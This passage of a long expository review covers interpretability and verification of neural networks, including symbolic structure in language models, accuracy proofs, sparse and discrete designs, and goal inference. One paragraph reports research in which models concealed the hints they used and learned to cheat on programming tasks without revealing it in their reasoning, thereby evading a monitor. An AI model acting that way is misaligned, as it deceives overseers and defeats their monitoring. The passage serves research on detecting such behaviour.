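The sums now differ, and a calculation called unbinding recovers the words. The inner product of each row with (½, ½) gives the subject, which is (2, 1), the vector for cats, in the first sentence and (1, 3), the vector for dogs, in the second. This works because (½, ½) has an inner product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The vector (½, −½) recovers the object in the same way.

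*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that such unbinding vectors always exist if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Linear independence limits the number of roles to the number of dimensions in a role vector. With more roles, unbinding becomes approximate, for the same reason that features in superposition interfere.

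A trained network need not display this pattern openly. McCoy and colleagues allow for a further step that stretches, rotates and resizes the grid into an ordinary activation vector:

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + f_n ⊗ r_n) + b

Here the f's are fillers, the r's are roles, ⊗ is the tensor product, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Someone reading the entries of h would not see a subject or object, but later layers can easily undo W.

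### Substituting the formula for the network's own vectors

McCoy and colleagues look for this structure with the DISCOVER method, which *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) first applied to recurrent networks. The researchers first guess which fillers and roles an input contains. They train the filler and role vectors, W and b so that the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's vector. Then they give the formula's output to the rest of the network and count how often the final answer is still right.

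One set of networks had learned to reverse lists of letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, at least 99.98% of answers were right in each of ten trained copies. Roles that gave only the position from the left worked poorly, so the formula's fit depends on which roles the researchers choose. The number of roles doesn't explain the success, because a scheme with 729 roles based on neighbouring letters did worse than the one with 21 two-sided positions.

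The researchers found similar structure in seven language models and studied one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, in detail. They gave it six tasks in four domains:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- logic, in the form of syllogisms about groups of people
- computer code, where the model had to give the output of a short Python program
- language, where it had to make sentences passive, put them in the present tense or turn them into questions

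For each prompt, the formula replaced the model's vectors for every token that could vary between prompts, in all 25 layers. The best roles described positions in the task, such as "adjective modifying the object", and each token's vector also had to include the tokens before it. With these roles, average accuracy on every task stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the model's own, with the largest gap on arithmetic.

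### Moving an adjective, and where the method fails

The formula also allows precise edits. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the part for "polite" as the object's adjective and added the part for "polite" as the subject's adjective. GPT-OSS then responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective this way succeeded 98.0% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, the average success rate was 90.3%.

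These edits come close to changing "depot" to "lab" in the symbolic planner, but they are less local. When the researchers replaced one word with another, changing only that word's vectors worked almost as well as also changing all the later ones. Changing only the word's vectors worked much less well when they moved a word, which suggests that the model spreads information about structure over many tokens.

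In another test, the researchers left certain pairs of fillers and roles out of DISCOVER's training. If the network combines fillers and roles systematically, the formula should still predict the missing pairs. It predicted them well on five of the six tasks but failed on arithmetic. On arithmetic validation problems with two unseen pairs, 43% of answers were right, below the 50% expected from placing the two leftover numbers at random.

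The researchers also checked whether their edits depended on grammar or only on word order. They paired sentences in which the edits moved an adjective between the same two word positions but between different grammatical roles, then applied each sentence's edit to the other. If the model tracks grammar, these swapped edits should fail. They worked at most 7% of the time with prepositional phrases ("behind the tutor"), but up to 61% of the time with relative clauses ("who the professor stops"). The model's roles for relative clauses therefore seem to mix grammar with word order.

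McCoy and colleagues also trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a whole sentence from GPT-OSS's vector for the full stop at its end. For complex sentences and a middle layer, the decoder was right 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% with the formula's. They conclude that the model has symbolic structure but realises it imperfectly. A proof about the formula would therefore describe a more regular system than the one in use, and might not hold for the model itself.

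### What clearly structured tasks leave untested

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a short symbolic program could solve all six tasks perfectly. They could therefore work out in advance which fillers and roles to try. Nobody has a list of fillers and roles for a goal like "help the user without misleading them", and most natural language tasks need statistical judgement as well as structure.

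The formula also describes only how the model stores its input. The model's own attention and MLP layers still turned the stored input into an answer, so any objective built into those layers would have stayed in place. The researchers left the vectors for the instructions and worked examples unchanged, since these were the same in every prompt. The experiments therefore show how the model represents a sentence it has to make passive, but not how it represents the aim of making it passive.

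A good fit also doesn't rule out other descriptions. Roles that contain more information than the network uses can fit just as well. In the 2018 experiments, multiplying fillers and roles entry by entry worked roughly as well as the tensor product once the vectors were long enough.

### Why agreement on samples is not a guarantee

DISCOVER's score counts correct answers. GPT-OSS solves 76% of the syllogisms, but a substitute that also solved 76% might fail on different ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, 2026) examines this problem for circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers think produce a behaviour. Many circuits closely reproduced the full model's correct answers but missed most of its errors. On a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, one circuit reproduced only 14.2% of the model's errors. Restoring some of the attention heads missing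 from the circuit raised this to 75.1% and reduced agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. A high score on correct answers can therefore hide a failure to reproduce the model's errors, which matter most to a safety engineer.

A simplified substitute can also behave differently from the original network on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, simplified transformers that had learned to handle nested brackets or complete computer code. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on new ones. Sometimes they did better than the originals on new inputs, so judging an original by its simplified version could make it look more reliable than it is.

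*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows that simplifying a network can drop a feature. When the experimenters kept only the two strongest directions in a network's activations, the network still identified an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a harder one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four directions. Testing only the easy feature would not have revealed this loss.

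### From an explanation to a proved accuracy

A proof has to cover every input, including those on which the description fits badly. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned an explanation of a small transformer into such a proof. They trained 151 networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

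The researchers found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. For the input 20, 19, 5, 3, the 20 gets about 77% of the attention and the 19 gets nearly all the rest. The network copies both into its output scores, and 20 gets the highest score.

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, without using this explanation. The result is exact, but larger systems have far too many possible inputs to check this way.

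A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If a network of this kind is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on mixtures of them. The simple inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 12, 25, 40, 31, it is enough to check inputs that end in 31, have 40 as their largest number and contain either 12 or 25 but not both. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. The order of the numbers barely affects the network, so the proof assumes the worst order each time instead of checking every order. It also reuses intermediate results and in total needs about four million times less arithmetic than brute force.

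Even shorter proofs find the worst case for different parts of the network separately, instead of going through every combination of three numbers. As with interval arithmetic, this loses information because the separate worst cases may belong to different inputs and never occur together. Gross and colleagues reduced the loss by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before taking the minimums, which doubled the accuracy they could prove.

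| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving the predictable part | 2 million | 34.9% |

All four rows concern the same networks, so the lower figures reflect weaker guarantees rather than more mistakes. These proofs cover all possible inputs, while most proofs from general-purpose verifiers cover small regions around chosen examples. But these proofs guarantee accuracy only on average, and a rule such as "never drive into a rack" needs a guarantee for every case.

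### How small errors add up

Researchers usually test an explanation by setting the unexplained part of a network to zero or to its average. A proof has to assume that the unexplained part takes its worst possible value. The difference can be large even when the unexplained part seems harmless. Setting the effect of word position on attention to zero left the accuracy of these networks essentially unchanged, at 99.93%, but a proof still has to bound that effect.

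The rest of the attention pattern is almost as simple as in the explanation. The table of how strongly each number attends to each other number can be approximated with only a small error by a single pattern that depends on size, which is about 620 times as strong as the next one. However, the network computes the table by multiplying four matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the four errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful.

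Depth makes this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives the general rule for a description that approximates every layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before the layer) + new error

K, the layer's Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two vectors. Suppose each layer adds an error of 0.01 and K is 2. The bound on the total error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two, and 10.23 after ten. If K were 1, the bound after ten layers would be 0.1.

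In practice, errors usually partly cancel, as overlaps between features do, but a proof that can't rule out the worst combination must assume they all add up. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why a network's errors cancel. They suggest that future work might estimate typical errors instead of worst-case ones, which would give tighter numbers but no strict guarantee.

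### Later proofs, up to 2026

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The researchers built an idealised network that followed their explanation exactly, then bounded how far the real network's scores could differ from it. For example, if the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the proof fails for that input, even if the real network is right.

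This method proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks, about three times faster than trying every input. It proved almost nothing for roughly half, and the researchers found that many of these networks work differently from the explanation. An older explanation of the same networks gave no useful bound for any of them. Yet experiments that edited activations supported that older explanation even for a network in which it could not be true.

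Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that an MLP layer in networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59 approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so its height can't differ from a rectangle's by more than twice the distance to the point where they meet. This limits the error for all inputs without running the network on any of them. For the main network, the proved limits were 48–70% of the size of the correct result, while the actual errors were 3–5%. Errors from rectangles that are too high partly cancel errors from those that are too low, but the researchers knew no quick way to calculate by how much.

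People had to write each of these proofs for a particular task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes a way to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features for many layers. The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders, that feature supplied only about 30% of a neuron's input. Training the crosscoder to concentrate the input raised the share to 80% but increased its reconstruction error by about 20%. The bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but useless for the whole model.

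*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses a network verifier to find circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both approaches still work only on small models. Even a good method for larger models would need explanations to start from. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, as Barez and colleagues point out, but a goal usually becomes apparent over many tokens.

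### Whether continuity or learning causes the unexplained error

The experiment by Wu and colleagues is the best evidence on this question, because their 100 networks had the same design and were equally continuous. The proofs worked very well for about half of the networks and failed for the rest, so continuity alone can't explain the failures. The networks differed in the solutions they had learned.

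An engineer could write weights for the largest-number task by hand, given enough dimensions. Attention would depend only on a number's size, and the network would copy numbers exactly. These weights would be as continuous as the trained ones but would leave no unexplained error. Making the trained weights discrete would not remove the error. If a network had a whole-number weight of 7 where the explanation predicted 6, a proof would still have to account for the difference.

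Continuity makes it easier for small errors to survive and spread. Training does little to remove errors that don't change the answer, and a smooth layer passes them on to the next, whereas a discrete step can erase them. Suppose attention in the largest-number network went entirely to the number with the highest attention score. For the input 20, 19, 5, 3, the 20 would get all the attention instead of 77%. Its score exceeds that of the 19 by about 1.24, so errors of up to 0.6 in every score would not affect what the network copies. Errors of 0.7 that lowered the 20's score and raised the 19's would move all the attention to the 19. A proof would therefore have to show that the errors at each step are too small to change its result, but it would not have to track them from layer to layer.

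McCoy and colleagues suggest that the small deviations could be noise, or could help networks combine strict rules with the statistical judgement that language requires. If they help, making a network exactly symbolic would make it easier to verify but worse at processing language.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces a circuit's attention with a symbolic program so that the mechanism is exactly specified. Further training can change only parameters that have no effect once the program is removed, so the network can't learn to bypass the program. A solver can then check whether the circuit makes the same decision as a reference program on every input in a stated set, whether each connection is necessary, and whether irrelevant changes to the input leave the decision unchanged. The guarantees cover only the modified circuit on that set of inputs, not the attention that the program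 replaced.

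## Networks built with discrete parts

Engineers can design a network so that training produces discrete states, instead of fitting a symbolic description to the network after training. If networks are hard to read, steer or check because they are continuous, a network with discrete states should be easier to read, steer or check. But the experiments are hard to interpret because most designs also make the network sparser, with fewer active units or fewer connections, and some give its units labels that people chose.

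### A fixed list of vectors

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, added lists of learned vectors, called codes, to trained transformers and then trained them further. When a part of the model produces an activation vector a, the software compares it with every code c on that part's list:

similarity = (a · c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖)

It then replaces a with the sum of the k most similar codes. Suppose the parcel robot's list contains (1, 0) for "heading for the depot" and (0, 1) for "heading for the lab", and k is 1. The vectors (0.9, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.6) both become (1, 0), so later layers receive the same vector in both cases. A boundary still lies halfway between the two codes, but the network itself now applies it. An engineer can redirect the robot by swapping one code for the other, much like editing a word in the symbolic planner.

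The researchers first tested the method on an artificial language with 100 hidden states, where they knew what the network had to represent. Codes identified single states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. When the researchers swapped in another state's codes, the network continued as if it were in that state. But this network had only one active code per list, and only 64% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the original. With 128 active codes, 96% were valid, but a state was then made of 128 items.

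The largest model had 410 million parameters. It predicted the next token with 46.7% accuracy, compared with 50.5% without codes. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters is about as accurate as the version with codes. Activating the codes for football raised the share of generated texts about football from 7.5% to 95%. But only the attention heads in this version had codes, so the MLP layers were still continuous. Tamkin and colleagues also found many codes without a clear meaning in their larger models. They point out that a network could use codes 1 and 2 together for happiness and codes 1 and 3 for cars, in which case the state would be discrete but its meaning would still be distributed.

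### Networks that convert to code

In 2023 Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen trained Transformer Programs, which are transformers that can be converted automatically into Python code. Each variable has a short list of possible values and its own part of the residual stream, so variables cannot overlap. An attention head becomes a rule such as "from position 3, look at position 6", and an MLP layer becomes a lookup table. Training starts with smooth approximations of discrete choices and gradually sharpens them, because discrete choices, like threshold units, provide no useful gradient.

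The programs almost perfectly solved most of a set of small algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and reversing short lists, but did worse on longer inputs. They also handled simple language tasks, such as finding names in news text. Nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of a modern language model.

A programmer can step through the resulting code with a debugger. But the converter names each variable after the part of the network that computes it, because it has no information about what the variable means. So the programmer can see every step without knowing what the program is for, as with the table that lists a move for each of the textbook robot's 64 states.

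### Labels that people choose

In a concept bottleneck, each unit stands for a named concept. In 2020 Koh and colleagues trained networks to estimate these concepts and then compute the answer from those estimates alone. One network graded arthritis in knee X-rays using clinical findings such as bone spurs. A doctor who disagrees with a finding can correct it, and the grade changes accordingly. The networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but people had to choose the concepts and label the training images with them. Sun and colleagues later added a concept layer to Llama 3 8B, along with unlabelled units for everything the named concepts leave out.

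The labels can be misleading because information leaks through the bottleneck. Suppose the parcel robot's "person ahead" score is 0.98 when a person is next to a blue door and 0.92 when a person is there without a blue door. An engineer would read both scores as "yes", but the next layer can detect the door by computing ReLU(score − 0.95), which is 0.03 with the door and 0 without it.

Leakage can occur even when a network isn't trained to produce such a code. In 2021 Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. A second network then used only these two scores to predict whether other digits were odd or even. The correct answer to both questions was "no" for all of these digits, but small differences in the scores let the second network do much better than chance.

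Discreteness helps here, because rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes these small differences, but it doesn't guarantee that a label is right. For example, the robot might have a yes-or-no concept "ladder on the floor" but almost never see ladders in training. If engineers train both halves of the network together, it may learn to set this bit whenever the robot sees a blue door, because doing so gives the later layers a useful signal and causes only a few labelling errors. A proof that the robot slows down whenever the ladder bit is on would then show that it slows down for blue doors, which doesn't establish that it slows down for ladders.

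### Cutting connections

A weight-sparse transformer keeps its activations continuous but has very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such models on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

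The researchers wrote 20 small tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One of its neurons responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which sets the type of closing mark.

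Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Although this signal varies continuously, people could read it well enough to predict a failure they had not seen.

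Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Their advantage, according to the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, is that researchers can be certain the parts interact sparsely.

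A small circuit may still misrepresent the model it came from. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, then used the same search method to look for a circuit that performs an absurd task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 parts and over 95% accuracy. In another test, the full model chose the right pronoun in 81% of sentences of a kind left out of the search, while many of the extracted circuits got nearly all of them wrong. Drori attributes these problems to the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

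In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". A weight counted as interpretable only if its rule reliably worked on new text. In the model from OpenAI, 15% of the nonzero weights passed.

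They also compared a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories. In the sparse model, 9.6% of nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% in the dense one. Discreteness can't explain this difference because both models have continuous activations. Part of the difference may arise because a dense model divides its work among far more weights, so each has a smaller effect that is harder to describe. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

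### Units pushed towards 0 and 1

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) presents a language model whose units behave almost like logical statements. Each MLP unit computes two values between 0 and 1, a and b, and outputs either a × b, meaning "a and b", or a × (1 − b), meaning "a and not b". The attention heads move values of the same form.

To push each value v towards 0 or 1, training adds the penalty v(1 − v), which is largest at ½. Its average over many inputs is

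average penalty = μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the average of v. A value that is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A value that is always 0 has the same penalty, although it carries no information. Training favoured such constants, and only 2% of the MLP values ended up as working detectors. Oskin added a second penalty for values that hardly vary and let training decide how far each unit should behave like an ordinary one. The share then rose to 78%.

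This model has 125 million parameters and predicts text about as well as an ordinary model of the same size, though the result comes from a single training run. It is also easier to edit in the middle and later layers, where changing a unit disturbed the model's other predictions 52 to 184 times less than an equally effective edit to an ordinary neuron did. There was little difference in the first few layers.

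Discrete units did not make the model's concepts easy to locate. A standard method could translate the contributions of only 39% of the MLP units into a recognisable category of words, and a better method could do so for 65%. In the first layer, four directions were enough to reproduce nearly all the effect of the "a and b" units. Late in the network, it took about 256 directions, and the concepts there tended to be abstract, matching no single word.

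### Reasoning in words or in vectors

The text a language model writes is already a discrete state that people can read. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The text so far determines all the internal vectors the model can use for its next token, so a long calculation has to pass through the text at some point. Each token can carry far less information than an internal vector. GPT-2 chooses each token from a list of 50,257, which conveys at most 16 bits, while a single internal vector in its smallest version has 768 numbers and takes up 12,288 bits at 16-bit precision.

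In 2024 Hao and colleagues, mostly at Meta, introduced Coconut, a method that feeds a model's last internal vector back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. They first trained GPT-2 on written reasoning steps, then gradually replaced the steps with vectors. The model got 34.1% of school mathematics problems right, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning. On a logic task with many possible paths to the answer, it got 97.0% right, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. The researchers suggest that a vector can keep several possible next steps open, while a written word commits the model to one.

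Later methods narrowed the gap in mathematics. In 2025 Shen and colleagues reported that their method, CODI, let GPT-2 reason in vectors nearly as accurately as in words. The same year, Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro, a family of models with up to 2.6 billion parameters that pass their vectors through the same layers several times before writing each token. On many tests they matched ordinary models several times their size. Researchers can translate some of the vectors into likely words, but no one can read them directly as they would read text.

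Written reasoning is easy to read, but it doesn't always reflect the computation that produced the answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A for new questions, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Researchers at Anthropic later added hints to questions for models trained to reason at length. When the models used a hint, they usually didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

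The text is still useful evidence, especially when a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor caught more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. But when they penalised the model for reasoning that looked like cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Training had made the text less informative, much as training can change what a labelled concept stands for. A monitor would lose even this imperfect evidence if the model reasoned in vectors instead of text.

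### Changing one thing at a time

Gao and colleagues tested whether sparse connections lead to discrete states. They put a step function at every point of their finished circuits, limiting each activation to two values, and found that many of the circuits still worked. But among models of the same total size, those with more nonzero weights tended to be easier to convert this way, even though their circuits were larger and so harder to read. These noisy results suggest that making a network sparser doesn't automatically make it more discrete. Some activations also had three meaningful values, such as one each for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

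The cleanest comparison is in *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a network to predict how blocks move when a simulated robot arm picks one up and places it. A narrow layer in the middle of the network describes the blocks and their relations. They trained two versions that differed only in this layer's activation function. One allowed any value between 0 and 1, and the other pushed values towards 0 or 1 during training.

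The smooth version's predictions were off by 2.01 cm on average, and the nearly discrete version's by 3.34 cm. The smooth version also did better when the robot searched through predicted positions directly. But when the researchers rounded both layers to get symbols for a planner, the nearly discrete version produced significantly more successful plans.

The lost accuracy matters because two scenes with the same symbols can respond differently to the same action. A symbolic planner that assumed the most common outcome reached the goal in 62% of problems with one action, but in only 22% of those with five. Dogangun and colleagues therefore used both versions. The robot uses symbols to find a plan, checks it by using the smooth network to predict where the blocks will end up, and falls back on the slower search if no plan passes. Plans that passed this check succeeded 94.2% of the time, and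 on the problems that symbols could solve, planning was about 155 times faster. In every case, the goal was a set of positions that each block had to reach within 5 cm, so discrete states did not make it easier to specify.

The table shows what each design changes.

| Design | Discrete states | Sparsity | Labels chosen by people | Largest network described here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook features | in the parts with codes | few active codes | no | 410 million parameters |
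| Transformer Programs | yes | few variables per part | no | small transformers |
| Concept bottlenecks | optional | not required | yes | 8 billion parameters |
| Weight-sparse transformers | no | few connections | no | tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Legible transformers | nearly | encouraged in training | no | 125 million parameters |
| Robot planning network | nearly | unchanged | no | small network |

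Discrete states make edits cleaner and symbolic search faster, and they block leaks that depend on small differences in a score. They usually reduce accuracy somewhat, and people still have to work out what each state means. Much of the gain in readability seems to come from sparsity, since weight-sparse models are also easier to read, even without discrete states.

Sparsity may also explain more of any gain in verification than discreteness does. Xiao and colleagues showed in 2018 that small image classifiers became much faster to verify when training made their weights sparse and kept their ReLUs from switching. The evidence on discrete networks is mixed. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), Jia and Rinard verified binarised image classifiers hundreds to thousands of times faster than real-valued networks of the same architecture. But they also trained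 their networks to be sparse and built a special solver for them, so discreteness alone may not explain the speed-up. The quantised networks that Huang and colleagues tested were harder to verify than their real-valued versions.

A direct test would compare two language models with the same architecture, training data, sparsity and ability, and no human labels, where one has discrete internal states and the other has continuous ones. Researchers could train the same hidden goal into both, then measure how often independent teams find it, how precisely they can change it, and how much a verifier can prove about each model. None of the experiments above does this. The robot study isolates the effect of discreteness, but only on prediction and planning, and the paired models trained on stories isolate the effect of sparsity instead.

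## Looking for goals inside trained networks

Researchers have not yet run such a comparison, but they have looked for goals inside ordinary continuous networks. In some of these networks, they found internal states that represent a target or a plan and steer behaviour towards it. These results are relevant to an older philosophical argument, which implies that some networks contain no separate state that could be a goal.

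### One set of weights for everything

In everyday psychology, people assume that beliefs and desires are separate states with their own meanings, and that each can cause an act on one occasion and play no part on another. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, illustrate this with Alice, who wants to send some e-mails and talk to her research assistant, and can do both at her office. When she goes there, other people assume that one of these desires, or both, made her go.

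They then trained a small network in which they could find no such states. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output, and it learned to judge 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have legs" (false). Each answer depended on many weights, each of which also contributed to many other answers. A second network learned the same statements plus "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no part of the difference corresponded to the extra statement. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs' fur helped cause a particular answer. They thought the argument extended to desires, in which case it would make no sense to ask which goal made such a network act.

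The difficulty comes from shared weights rather than continuity. If every weight had been a whole number between −3 and 3, each would still have contributed to many answers. The conclusion covers only networks that spread information this widely and have no interpretable units, and it would take experiments to find out whether a modern network is one of them.

A computer can scatter a document's sentences across its memory and still delete any one of them, and a network might likewise store its statements separately in a hidden code. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but saw no reason to expect one. Language models have since provided some evidence for one. In 2022 Meng and colleagues altered the weights of one layer so that a model's output put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while most other facts tested stayed the same. Shone and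 Dunlap found that facts can be distributed over many neurons and still be readable. But later tests showed that the separation is imperfect, because such edits often fail to change other facts that follow from the edited one.

Other critics proposed that a belief is a pattern of activations. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, but a pattern of activations disappears with the next input. They also rejected the idea that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern, because all the dispositions sit in the same weights and so, in their view, can't act separately.

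In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers uses both ideas, placing lasting beliefs and desires in a network's weights and currently active ones in its activations. An engineer who wants to know why the parcel robot is driving to the depot needs only the active ones.

Suppose the robot can both deliver parcels and recharge at the depot. Its network has one activation for each reason, and the robot sets off if they add up to at least 0.8. If the activations are 1 for the parcel and 0 for recharging, only the parcel made it go. If both are 1, either would have been enough, so switching off one of them changes nothing, and an engineer who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters. If they are 0.5 and 0.4, the robot needed both. Alice's question has an answer in each case, even though the activations are continuous,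 which only means that a reason can contribute to a greater or lesser degree.

### What a goal is besides a concept

Finding an active concept is not enough to identify a goal. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Knowing the full proposition is not enough either, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that wants a war. Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the search for both the propositions a system represents and its attitudes towards them. The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes. Describing a system in these terms need not imply that it has a mind. In his example, a thermostat may represent that the temperature is 60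 degrees and aim for 70.

Experiments can sometimes distinguish a belief from a goal with the same content. Suppose an engineer finds a state in the robot's network that stands for "the depot door is open", and switches it on while the door is closed. The state works as a belief if the robot drives into the door, and as a goal if the robot presses the door button and waits. A detector that shows only whether the state is active can't distinguish the two.

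### Many rewards for the same behaviour

In the 1970s the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis each asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch. Chalmers explains that Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour, while Lewis's may use every physical fact about the person. The difference matters because too many different goals fit the same behaviour, even in a tiny discrete world. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell analysed this ambiguity in the inverse problem, which is to infer the reward from the behaviour.

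Suppose the robot's world has three states in a row, the lab, the corridor and the depot. At each step the robot moves forward or back, and it stays where it is if there is nowhere further to go. An observer sees that it always moves forward. Let l, c and d be the rewards for each step spent in the lab, the corridor and the depot, and let every step's reward count half as much as the previous one's. The total value of being in each state and always moving forward is then

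V(depot) = d + d/2 + d/4 + … = 2d

V(corridor) = c + ½ × 2d = c + d

V(lab) = l + ½(c + d)

Staying at the depot is at least as good as going back if 2d ≥ c + d. Leaving the lab is at least as good as staying if c + d ≥ l + ½(c + d). These conditions simplify to

c ≤ d and l ≤ (c + d)/2

The condition for the corridor follows from these two conditions. Infinitely many rewards satisfy them, including the four in the table. The last column shows what the robot would do if the depot closed, so that moving forward from the corridor left it there.

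| Lab | Corridor | Depot | Best behaviour now | Best behaviour with the depot closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | always forward | anything |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | always forward | wait in the corridor |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | always forward | return to the lab |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | anything, including always forward | anything |

Ng and Russell suggested choosing small rewards that make the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives. This rule selects a reward but can't show that the reward is the robot's actual goal. In 2018 Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the problem gets worse if the observer doesn't assume the robot is competent. A robot that always drives to the depot might have the goal of reaching the lab and be extremely bad at getting there.

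Every state in this example is discrete, and the robot's entire behaviour can be listed as "forward" three times. Evidence from inside the robot would help identify its goal. If the robot computes the values of the depot, corridor and lab before it moves, and an engineer finds the numbers 2, 1 and 0.9 in its memory, only the third row of the table matches. Those numbers are continuous, and they reveal more about the goal than the discrete list of moves does.

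### Wrong goals from correct rewards

The same ambiguity can lead training to produce the wrong goal. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player earns a reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct in every training level, but going right earned as much as getting the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

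Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described another case that year. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it too and lost points.

A network with discrete states could have made either mistake, because both goals fit all the training data. Discrete states could help only after training, if they made it easier to see which goal the agent had learned.

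### Moving the cheese inside a network

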